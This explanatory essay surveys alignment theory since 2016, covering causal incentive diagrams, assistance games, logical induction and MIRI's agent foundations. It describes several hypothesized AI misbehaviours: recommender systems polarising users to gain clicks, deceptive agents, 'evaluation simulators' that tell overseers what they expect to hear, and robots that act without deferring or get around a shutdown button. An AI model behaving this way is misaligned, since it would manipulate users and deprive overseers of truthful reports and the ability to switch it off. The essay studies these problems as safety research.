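# What the record of alignment theory since 2016 shows about research strategy

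## What were the two strategies, and who followed them?

Alignment theory is mathematical and conceptual work on how to make AI systems do what their designers or users intend. This is hard even for very simple machines. A designer who rewards a cleaning robot for every bit of dirt it picks up also unintentionally rewards it for dumping the dirt out and picking it up again. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this example, which comes from a standard AI textbook. An engineer can fix one robot, but alignment theorists want to state the general problem precisely enough to prove things about it, including about systems that nobody has built yet.

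Alignment theorists need a formalism, meaning a set of mathematical definitions in which they can state a problem and prove theorems about it. Since 2016 they have followed two strategies for getting one. Some adapt a formalism that another field already uses and state alignment problems in it. Others invent a new formalism because they think the existing ones leave out the problem.

### What a formalism does for a problem

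The history of computer chess illustrates what a formalism is for. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued in an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, that no mere mechanism could play the game. He reasoned that each step in a calculating machine follows necessarily from the last, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution that involved searching back through a tree of possible continuations. The full tree is far too large to build, but a programmer who knows about it knows what a practical shortcut is meant to approximate and can explain why it should work.

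Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, tell this story to argue that general intelligence still lacks its equivalent of Shannon's tree. They concede that in many fields the application came before the theory, but argue that where mistakes can be fatal, certain theoretical insights have to come first. This argument supports having some kind of formalism, and it applies equally to a borrowed one and a new one.

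### Adapting

The case for adapting an existing formalism is mostly that it saves work. Researchers can use theorems that are already proved and algorithms that are already written, and the formalism has a community of reviewers who can tell whether a result is correct and new.

One borrowed formalism is the influence diagram, which decision analysts developed to help people make choices. It is a graph in which nodes stand for quantities and arrows show which quantities depend on which. The nodes include decision nodes, which represent what the decision-maker controls, and utility nodes, which represent what the decision-maker wants more of. In a causal influence diagram, the arrows must also represent cause and effect, in the sense that the computer scientist Judea Pearl made precise.

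*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the same tool to predict how a machine learning system will behave if it is good at optimising its objective. Take a system that picks posts to show a user and earns reward for clicks. The diagram has a decision node (the posts), a utility node (the clicks) and an ordinary node between them (the user's opinions). Arrows run from posts to clicks, from posts to opinions, and from opinions to clicks. Because a path leads from the posts through the opinions to the clicks, the system may be able to get more clicks by changing what the user thinks, which its designers do not want. An analyst can see this possibility from the diagram before estimating any probabilities. This kind of research is called causal incentive analysis, and it is the first of the three programmes discussed here. Its main contributors worked at DeepMind and the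 University of Oxford.

The second programme started from inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which scores outcomes, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well. The inverse problem is to infer someone's reward function from their behaviour. This looks like an easy route to alignment, in which a robot watches people, works out what they want, and acts on it.

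Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, saw two flaws in this. The first, which is easy to fix, is that a robot that copies the reward function of a person who wants coffee will want coffee itself, when it should want the person to have coffee. The second is that the standard method assumes the person acts as efficiently as possible, but someone making coffee efficiently is a poor teacher. A good teacher would slow down, explain the steps and show where the spare supplies are.

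They therefore proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, later called an assistance game. It has two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows at the start what that reward is.

Assistance games also show how adapting existing methods can save work. Computing the best joint plan for two cooperating players who each hold private information is, in general, very hard. In an assistance game, the only private information is the human's knowledge of the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used that fact to convert the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of a single agent that acts step by step with part of the situation hidden from it. If the world has *S* possible states and there are *T* possible reward functions, the converted problem has *S* × *T* hidden states. It can still be very hard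 to solve, but general algorithms for POMDPs already existed. Two years later, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) changed one step that such algorithms use and applied the change to several existing solvers.

### Inventing

The argument for inventing new tools is that borrowed ones come with assumptions, some of which remove the thing that needs explaining. The best-known advocates of this strategy worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California that set out its first technical agenda in 2014. The research that followed from that agenda is called agent foundations, the search for basic mathematical descriptions of reasoning, decision and goals in agents.

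One such assumption puts the agent outside the world it acts on. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use two characters to explain the problem with this. Alexei is playing a video game. He interacts with it only through the screen and controller, and he can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't hold a complete model of it in her mind, and she is made of the same stuff, so events in it can alter her. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner, is a good mathematical theory of Alexei. It considers every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Nobody has a comparable theory of Emmy, and real AI systems are in her position.

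The gap shows up in quite ordinary calculations. A textbook way to choose between actions is to work out the expected result given each one and take the best. Now suppose the agent understands its own workings well enough to be certain that it will not take action *A*. Then P(*A*) = 0, and the probability of any outcome *B* given *A* is

P(*B* | *A*) = P(*A* and *B*) / P(*A*) = 0/0.

The formula assigns no value to an option the agent was supposed to consider. Alexei does not have this problem because he does not have to model himself.

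Another assumption is logical omniscience, which means that a reasoner knows everything that follows from what it knows. Soares and Fallenstein point out that game theory, standard probability theory and Bayesian networks all rely on it. They describe a box containing an elaborate chain-reaction machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone could know every part of the machine and still be unsure which chute the ball will fall into, because tracing the chain reaction takes too long. Logical uncertainty is this kind of doubt about facts that already follow from what one knows.

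Probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematical facts. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it is a mathematical truth, so it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require that when one statement implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. A perfect probabilistic reasoner would then have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. A sensible person who has not computed the digit violates these laws by giving the claim a probability of about 10%.

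The third programme, logical induction, is MIRI's answer. It assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It treats each probability as the price of a share that will be worth a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Roughly, the central requirement is that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy and risking a limited sum can make unlimited profits against those prices. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), an outside account, calls the method the "crown jewel" of work on logical uncertainty. It also explains that the method is more than a market in what will be proved, because statements that no proof will ever settle get prices too, and the prices of a statement and its negation are meant to add up to one.

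MIRI also made a broader argument for new concepts, under the name "deconfusion". In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that words such as "optimization" were still too muddled to support precise work on alignment. He cited electromagnetism as a precedent. Michael Faraday could pass on his intuitions only through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, and James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few lines of mathematics that anyone with the training could use. But Maxwell had Faraday's experiments to work from, and theorists writing about machines smarter than people have no comparable experimental record.

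The two camps could also be disagreeing because they have different systems in mind. A causal influence diagram has a separate kind of node for the agent's decision, so whoever draws it has already decided where the agent ends and the world begins. This seems harmless for a system that recommends posts, but it might not be for a machine that can rewrite its own code.

### From 2016 to 2026

The main dates are these.

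- June 2016: the Berkeley group publishes the first assistance game. In July MIRI adds a note to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), giving the 2014 agenda its "agent foundations" title to distinguish it from a second agenda planned to run in parallel.
- September 2016: MIRI researchers publish *Logical Induction*.
- 2017: MIRI starts new research directions while continuing with agent foundations, according to *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update*. The new work involves building software to test ideas, and from 2018 MIRI keeps its results private by default.
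- February 2019: *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) sets out an early version of causal incentive analysis. *Embedded Agency* appears in the same month.
- December 2020: MIRI announces that the directions it began in 2017 have largely failed. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares is unsure whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. The verdict does not cover agent foundations, and *MIRI 2020 updates and strategy* lists two pieces of new theory as the most interesting work MIRI had made public that year.
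- February 2021: *Agent Incentives* combines and extends the earlier papers on causal incentives.
- January 2023: *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) extends the causal framework to several agents and uses an assistance game as one of its examples.
- 2023: MIRI makes policy and public communication its main priorities.
- June 2024: the agent-foundations team leaves MIRI to continue as independent researchers. *MIRI updates*, the newsletter with the news, puts this down to the leadership's growing doubt that such work would yield significant results in time.
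- June 2026: MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduces AI StopWatch, a running commentary on AI news for a general audience.

### A range rather than two camps

All three programmes combine adapting and inventing to some degree. Logical induction is the clearest case of inventing, but its central requirement is adapted from an older one. In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability by showing that anyone who breaks them will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken this requirement so that a reasoner need only be safe from bettors with limited computing time.

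Causal incentive analysis moved the other way, from borrowed concepts towards new ones. Its first definitions stayed close to those of decision analysis, and they turned out not to fit. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey (2020) objected that the 2019 version counted an agent as having an incentive to cause events that it could not cause. Combining influence diagrams with Pearl's causal models solved this by making sharper definitions possible. By 2021 Everitt and colleagues were presenting two concepts as new. A response incentive exists when every optimal way of acting responds to changes in some variable. An instrumental control incentive concerns whether the agent can raise its own utility through a variable, such as the opinions in the recommender example. Even the hybrid of diagrams and causal models had a precursor in a 2002 proposal by the statistician Philip Dawid.

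Assistance games fall between the two strategies, because the Berkeley group dropped a core assumption of inverse reinforcement learning and then converted the result into a standard problem.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses an old formalism, AIXI, to study a problem that MIRI had given as a reason for building new ones. AIXI describes an agent that is separate from its environment. The paper tries to embed the agent in its environment by having it predict its own actions with the same machinery it uses to predict its observations. People in the field had usually assumed, without proving it, that this obvious approach fails, and the paper examines how it fails.

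A quick reading of these ten years is that the next researcher should borrow, because the researchers who borrowed their mathematics kept building on it, while the institute most committed to inventing gave up on its own programme. A defender of inventing could reply that the borrowers lasted because they chose problems that the old tools could already express. Either way, what happened to three programmes and one institute can guide decisions about what to work on or fund next only if it is good evidence about the strategies themselves, rather than about the people, the money, the timing or the difficulty of the problems each group took on.

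## What has causal incentive analysis produced?

Causal incentive analysis has produced graphical tests for incentives, formal definitions of agency, intention and deception, and theorems about what capable agents must know. Its contributors have also published some of the best reasons to be careful with the graphical tests.

The decision analysts Ronald Howard and James Matheson set out influence diagrams in 1984. In 2003 Daphne Koller and Brian Milch extended the diagrams to several agents, each with its own decision and utility nodes. As Benthall and Lujan (2026) explain in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, this allowed compact descriptions of games that would be unmanageable with every sequence of moves written out. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* credits both pairs. Causal incentive analysis works out what the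 best possible policy would do in such a diagram, where a policy is a rule for choosing the agent's actions based on what it observes.

### Four incentive concepts

Everitt and colleagues define four concepts, each of which concerns an agent and some variable *X* in its environment. The tests for two of them use a trimmed graph, made by deleting the arrows into the decision from observations that are useless to the agent. An observation is useless if it carries no information about the agent's utility beyond what the agent's other observations give it. The analyst finds these observations with d-separation, a standard rule for reading off a graph whether one variable can carry information about another.

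| Concept | Question | Graphical test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of information | Would the agent do better if it could observe *X* before deciding? | After adding an arrow from *X* to the decision, *X* is a useful observation |
| Response incentive | Does every optimal policy respond to changes in *X*? | The trimmed graph has a directed path from *X* to the decision |
| Value of control | Would the agent do better if it could set *X* itself? | The trimmed graph has a directed path from *X* to utility |
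| Instrumental control incentive | Can the agent gain utility by using its decision to change *X*? | The graph has a directed path from the decision through *X* to utility |

Everitt and colleagues proved all four tests sound and complete. Soundness means that if a graph fails a test, no choice of probabilities on that graph can produce the incentive. Completeness means that if the graph passes, at least one choice of probabilities does, although the design's actual probabilities may not. An analyst can therefore rule out an incentive without knowing the probabilities, provided that the graph is right.

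Part of this was also new to decision analysts. Howard had defined value of information in 1966, but a 1999 attempt to prove the test complete contained mistakes. Everitt and colleagues gave the first correct proof, and two other papers reached the same result independently after the preprint appeared. Adapting ideas from an established field is supposed to bring this kind of outside scrutiny.

The four concepts can apply differently to the same variable. Suppose a university trains a model to predict applicants' grades, and the model sees each applicant's high school. In the diagram, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects grades. Race has no value of information, because it would add nothing useful to the school data. But race can have a response incentive, since a different race could have meant a different school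 and so a different prediction. If the university hides the high school from the model, the response incentive disappears, but race now has value of information, so a model given access to race would use it. Everitt and colleagues prove that a response incentive on a sensitive attribute exists exactly when every optimal policy violates counterfactual fairness, which requires that the decision would have been the same had the attribute been different.

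### The recommender

The recommender that earns reward for clicks has an instrumental control incentive over the opinions a user holds after seeing its posts, because a path runs from the posts through those opinions to clicks. It has no such incentive over the user's original opinions, because no arrow runs from its decision to them. The original opinions still have value of control, since the system could earn more from a user who started out with other views.

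An example with invented numbers illustrates what the definition measures. The system can show calm posts or angry posts. Calm posts leave the user moderate, and a moderate user clicks on 50% of calm posts but would click on only 40% of angry posts. Angry posts polarise the user, and a polarised user clicks on 70% of them, so the best policy is to show angry posts. If the system showed angry posts while the user's opinions stayed as calm posts would have left them, the click rate would drop from 70% to 40%.

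The formal definition makes the same comparison. Write *U* for the agent's utility and *X*<sub>*d*</sub> for the value that *X* would have taken under some decision *d*. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on *X* if, under every optimal policy,

E[*U* with *X* set to *X*<sub>*d*</sub>] ≠ E[*U*],

where both expectations depend on what the agent has observed, and everything except *X* and its consequences follows the agent's actual decision. In the example the two sides are 40% and 70%. Angry posts are the better choice only because they polarise the user.

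Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead of real ones. A separately trained model predicts how the user would respond with their original opinions. In the new diagram, arrows run to the utility node from the posts and the model of the original opinions, but no path leads there from the influenced opinions. In the example, the predicted click rate is now 50% for calm posts and 40% for angry ones, so the system shows calm posts.

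This removes the incentive, but the posts still influence the user. If a moderate user would click on 60% of angry posts, the redesigned system would choose angry posts and polarise the user as a side effect. Everitt and colleagues deliberately leave side effects out of the definition, which covers only influence that helps the system meet its objective. It makes sense to single out that kind of influence, because a system that benefits from shifting opinions will tend to find better ways of shifting them. But a designer who cares what happens to users has to check for side effects separately.

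### One graph, two systems

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, including Everitt, pointed out a more serious problem with the redesign. In practice, developers often train a click predictor on past clicks from users whom earlier posts had already influenced. If people reacted differently to posts, the predictor would be different, and so would the system's best policy. The system would then be adapting to how its posts change people, which is a sign that it is influencing them in a goal-directed way.

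Everitt and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They warned that the predictor must not absorb the effect of earlier posts, and suggested training it on how many clicks each post would get if offered alone. However, the recommender's influence diagram is the same whether the predictor is trained carefully or carelessly, even though the recommender is safe only with careful training. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the example "casts doubt on the reliability of graphical incentive analysis".

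Their repair gives every variable a second node, which stands for the rule that determines that variable. Arrows between these extra nodes show where one rule depends on another. The original tests are reliable only when no rule except the agent's own depends on other rules. This assumption is often fair, but it fails for the recommender with the careless predictor.

Kenton and colleagues also discuss an objection that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised privately in 2019. Many reinforcement learning systems have a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor, which uses those predictions to choose actions. An analyst could reasonably draw a diagram in which only the critic is an agent and its utility is the accuracy of its predictions. In that diagram, neither the state of the world nor the reward lies on a path from the critic's decision to its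 utility, so the test implies that the system isn't trying to influence either one. This is plainly wrong, because such a system is designed to get reward.

To avoid mistakes like this, Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way, which an experimenter can test. In their example, a mouse can go left or right for cheese, and it changes direction if it learns that the cheese has been moved. A thermostat fails the test because it will not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers would pass. By the same reasoning, a training process usually counts as an agent, and the finished policy usually does not unless it can still adapt while it runs. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight into where simple agents get their goals, but it is less convenient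 for someone who has to assess a finished model.

The definition also brings the two strategies closer together. Kenton and colleagues say it closely matches one by Scott Garrabrant, first author on *Logical Induction*, in which agents are ways for the future to influence the past. But their algorithm for finding agents fails on assistance games, because the human and the robot share a utility and the algorithm therefore assigns all their decisions to a single agent.

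Even with the extra nodes, an analyst has to choose the variables. If the analyst leaves out the real utility, the algorithm labels whatever feeds into that utility as the utility. Everitt and colleagues admit that the tests can't compare the strength of two incentives and that the diagrams are poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time. They add that designers often know the relevant causes because they built them, which is true of a reward function but less true of a user's opinions.

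### Intention and deception

Incentive analysis identifies what would benefit an AI system, but people who worry about deceptive systems also want to know what a system is trying to do and what it believes. In *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, Ward, Toni and colleagues (2023) defined deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not believe to be true. They stated this definition in structural causal games, which are influence diagrams with several agents and an explicit function for every variable except the decisions. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), by an overlapping team, then formalised intention and linked it to behaviour that researchers can look for in language models.

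The definition is precise enough for an algorithm to check. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) gives an algorithm that searches the possible settings of a game for one in which the speaker intends to cause the listener's decision, the listener believes a false statement, and the speaker does not believe it. A "shield" built on this check found the best honest policy in both of the paper's examples. A blunter method, which stops the agent from benefiting from any influence on the listener, worked in one example but failed in the other, where influencing the listener was the only way to get any reward. A definition of deception is therefore worth having in addition to a test for control incentives, because many useful systems have to influence people honestly. Two small games are limited evidence, however. Ward and colleagues also ran experiments with reinforcement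 learning agents and language models, and report that their results can reduce deception in both.

The definition is harder to apply outside a game, because someone has to establish what a model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that this can be much harder for a language model than for a person or an animal. A change of context easily alters what the model appears to believe, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

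### What capable agents must know

The programme's most ambitious results concern what an agent needs to know. A causal model of the world lets an agent work out what to do when conditions change. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that, for a large class of problems, an agent can't cope with such changes without one.

"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" gives the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. She knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients. To keep making good decisions, she needs to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. In the paper's theorem, an agent is told what has changed in its environment and must act well without retraining. A local change alters an environment variable in a way that doesn't depend on the other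 variables. Suppose the agent acts optimally after every possible local change and every random mixture of such changes. Then an outsider who sees only its policies can reconstruct the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence its utility. The proof varies the mixtures and records where the best decision switches, and these switching points determine the probabilities. If the agent falls short of the optimum by a small amount δ, the error in the reconstruction grows in proportion to δ.

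The theorem rests on two main assumptions.

- The agent's decision must not affect the parts of the environment that its utility depends on. This fits a classifier but not a robot that moves things around. Richens and Everitt expected that others could relax this assumption, and a 2025 paper by Ceriscioli and Mohan partly did.
- The best policy must depend on the environment, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to adapt to.

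The result also excludes a negligible set of finely tuned environments, in which some variable changes without ever affecting expected utility.

A sceptic could object that assuming an agent responds perfectly to every change more or less assumes the conclusion. Richens and Everitt reply that the result is stronger than that, because the policies show only how one decision responds, yet they contain the causal relations among variables the agent never observes. The robustness requirement is still extreme, and no real system meets it. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would reveal some causal knowledge, though less than the full model.

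The theorem did improve on its best-known predecessor. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby titled their 1970 paper "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System," but Richens and Everitt point out that the proof shows only that some optimal regulator responds to each state in a fixed way, which could be trivial.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replaced changes in the environment with a variety of goals. Their agent lives in a world with finitely many states, sees all of it, and can get from any state to any other. It receives goals made up of as many as *n* steps in sequence, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Let *P* be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Then the agent's policy determines an estimate of *P* whose error is at most

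√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an outcome with an even chance (*P* = 0.5) and goals of up to 51 steps, the error is at most 0.10 if the agent always does as well as possible. If its chance of success is only half the best possible, the bound rises to about 0.14. The bound falls as goals get longer, so even an unreliable agent must encode an accurate model if it can pursue long enough plans.

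The estimate comes from offering the agent either-or goals. A maintenance robot might have to repair a machine or find an engineer, and its choice shows which it is more likely to achieve. Enough of these choices give a close estimate of the probabilities. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and it improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

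They also proved that an agent which cares only about the immediate result of its next action needs no world model. They note that the theorem shows that a model exists in the policy, not that the agent plans with it. For safety, the hope is that overseers could extract what a capable system knows about its surroundings. That would require algorithms that work far beyond 20 states and a version of the theorem for agents that see only part of their world. The 2025 proof relies on Markov processes and a logic of time that computer scientists use to specify tasks, not on influence diagrams, so it supports adapting in general more than this particular formalism. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), on decisions under uncertainty, continues this research and cites both theorems.

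### The limits of training for honesty

In 2021 Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu informally posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train an AI system to report what it knows, including about things its developers can't observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) stated the problem with causal influence diagrams and proved a limit on what training can achieve.

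Their version uses one diagram for the real environment and another for the agent's beliefs about it. An answer is truthful if it matches reality, and honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable. A football referee who overrules a correct call because he wrongly thinks his linesmen have taken bribes is honest but not truthful. The developers can reward only what they can observe, so no arrow runs from a hidden variable to the training reward.

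Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. A human engineer labels the training examples, all of them correctly. Two policies get a perfect score in training. One reports whether the code is correct, and the other reports what the engineer would say. Their answers differ only on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues call an agent with the second policy an evaluation simulator.

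The theorem assumes that the evaluator never errs during training but would err in some situation outside it, and that the training method is indifferent between all agents that perform optimally in training. Under these assumptions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. Both goals reward the same behaviour throughout training, so an agent with the wrong goal can also perform optimally, and an indifferent method does not rule it out. A companion result shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every optimal agent is an evaluation simulator.

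The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty from feedback on behaviour alone. It does not show that dishonest agents are likely, and an actual training method may favour some solutions over others that score equally well. It also does not cover methods that look inside the agent, which Friedl and colleagues suggest using to provide feedback. Since the conclusion follows quickly from assuming indifference, the theorem is mainly useful for identifying the assumption that a solution has to break.

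Christiano and his co-authors had already described the central worry, under the name "human simulator". The borrowed formalism added a proof and more precision. The 2021 document did not specify who the relevant variables were hidden from, and Friedl and colleagues settle on whoever asks the questions. They also use the 2024 theorem on causal models to show that a capable enough agent with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. But all this assumes that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and the 2021 document had treated a mismatch between human and machine concepts as part of the problem. Someone who favours inventing over borrowing could fairly say that the borrowed formalism left out the hardest part, though Friedl and colleagues present the shared variables as an assumption for later work to relax.

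A lemma used to prove the impossibility theorem also limits incentive analysis. If two goals reward the same behaviour in training, an agent may learn either one and pursue it outside training. The graphical tests, however, describe policies that are optimal for the utility in the analyst's diagram. If predicted and real clicks always agreed during the redesigned recommender's training, it could have learned to pursue real clicks instead, and the diagram used to clear it would no longer describe it.

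### Who has used it

The Causal Incentives Working Group, which brings together the main contributors, lists 20 papers from 2019 to 2024. It marks two as superseded, and 16 of the others appeared in journals or at conferences, which is one measure of progress. The paper proving the 2024 theorem received an honourable mention for the outstanding paper award at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Another paper on the list uses the extra nodes from *Discovering Agents* to define different decision theories, a central subject in agent foundations. The group also released PyCID, a software library for analysing the diagrams.

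Researchers in other fields have begun to build on this work. Benthall and Lujan extend the formalism to model computing systems in economic terms, including agents with limited memory, and have released their own software.

There is much less evidence that AI developers have used this work. The applications that Everitt and colleagues list are all research papers, on topics such as reward tampering and whether an agent lets people interrupt it. None describes how a laboratory trained or assessed a system it released. Because some contributors worked at DeepMind, the programme could more easily reach a large laboratory's practice, but their employment there does not show that the laboratory used the results.

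The nearest thing to practical use comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. Its *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* defines strategic deception as an attempt to systematically cause a false belief in order to accomplish some outcome. It adapts this definition partly from Ward and colleagues, but states it in words, without the causal game. It also replaces "intentionally" with "in order to accomplish some outcome", on the grounds that the two are almost the same in theory but the new wording is much easier to apply.

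## What have assistance games produced?

The best-known result about assistance games concerns whether a machine that is still learning what a person wants would let that person switch it off. Theorists have spent much of the past decade working out how far that result extends. Nobody solved a large assistance game until 2025.

### How the game works

An assistance game has these parts:

- a set of states, which describe the world
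- one set of actions for the human and another for the robot
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions
- a set of possible reward parameters, where each parameter θ stands for one thing the human might want
- a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*<sub>H</sub>, *a*<sub>R</sub>; θ), which pays both players the same amount
- starting probabilities for the states and parameters, which both players know, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

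The game begins with a randomly drawn state and θ, and only the human sees θ. At each step both players see the state, act, collect the same reward and see what the other did. Solving the game means finding the pair of policies with the highest expected total reward.

Fern and colleagues had published a similar model in 2014, the hidden-goal Markov decision process, which treats the human as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the human a player, which gives the human a reason to teach.

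In one assistance game, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. A robot watches and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Someone working alone would do best to make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that sees this and expects efficient behaviour learns only that the human prefers paperclips, so it makes 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot infers that the human values the two almost equally, and it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's own items are then worth 0.04 less, but the total rises from 47.84 to 51.

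### The off switch

Almost any goal gives a capable machine a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the goal would change this. In the game, a robot is considering an action whose value to the human is *U*. The human knows *U*, but the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot can act without asking the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

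Acting at once is worth E[*U*] on average, and switching off is worth 0. A rational human allows the action if *U* is positive and otherwise switches the robot off, so deferring is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as *U* and at least as large as 0. The same must then be true of the averages:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

Deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. Suppose *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 6 − 8 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring is worth 6, because the human lets the good action through and blocks the bad one.

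This is a version of a standard decision-theory theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average. The human's choice carries information about whether *U* is positive. A lightning strike that disabled the robot would carry none, so the robot would have no reason to leave itself exposed to lightning.

Soares, of MIRI, and his co-authors approached the shutdown problem in 2015 by modifying the machine's utility function. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this could at best make a machine indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. In the off-switch game, the robot has a positive reason to defer, which nobody has to program in separately.

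### When the robot stops deferring

The theorem assumes a rational human. If the human instead makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = 4.6 under the beliefs above, which is still the best option. But if the robot also becomes 95% sure that *U* is +10, acting is worth 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 and deferring is worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 20 = 8.45, so the robot acts without asking. It does this whenever its confidence exceeds 18/19, or about 94.7%. With a human who never errs, deferring would be worth 9.5 at 95% confidence, and the robot would still defer.

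Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard this as sensible in some cases. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) worked out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the choice depends on only five statistics. The paper grew out of a workshop in MIRI's MIRIx series. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate over whether conditional deference is desirable or a flaw.

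MIRI calls a broader version of the problem "fully updated deference". The robot defers because the human knows something it doesn't. But it could also learn this by watching people and asking questions, and would then have no reason to defer. A robot that foresees this does better, by its own standards, if it avoids shutdown now, finishes learning and then acts.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument with a machine that aims to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is uncertain about the colour, so it asks people, they say red, and it makes red paperclips. Its uncertainty doesn't protect anyone because it doesn't cover the part of the goal that is wrong.

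Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the original Berkeley papers, replied that such a machine is certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers had given zero probability to every goal except paperclips. A machine that started with broad uncertainty would ask permission, act cautiously and keep learning. If it ended up with a goal that gave people 99.9% of what the right goal would, they would probably still be much better off than without the machine.

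Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI answered that a machine stops investigating when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He also doubted that anyone can write a rule that would lead a machine to learn something close to human values from people. He argued that a perfect rule would make the machine safe by giving it the right goal, but that people still couldn't correct the machine if they had made a mistake in the rule. According to Astral Codex Ten, the central disagreement is whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that no evidence would correct.

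*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a simple example of such a model. A safe action is worth 1 to the human, and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which makes the robot compute 2 + 52θ instead. With this error, the robot values the risky action at 2 or 54. Both are greater than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human tells it about θ. In 5% of games, the error is present and θ = 1, so the human loses 50. These games lower the expected value by 2.5, and the other games can add at most 1.9, so the expected value is negative whatever the human does.

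Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help if the robot treats it as more advice about θ. If programmers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown instruction, the human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it doesn't comply, which gives an expected value of 0.9. But the loss returns if the faulty robot can find a way around the shutdown button.

Carey, whose research MIRI supported, concluded that designers should want a small, verifiable shutdown module that works even when the rest of the system is wrong. He thought it feasible to describe such a system within the assistance-game framework. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), which also stays within the framework, attaches a shutdown instruction to each act and requires that preferences about shutdown not depend on preferences about the task.

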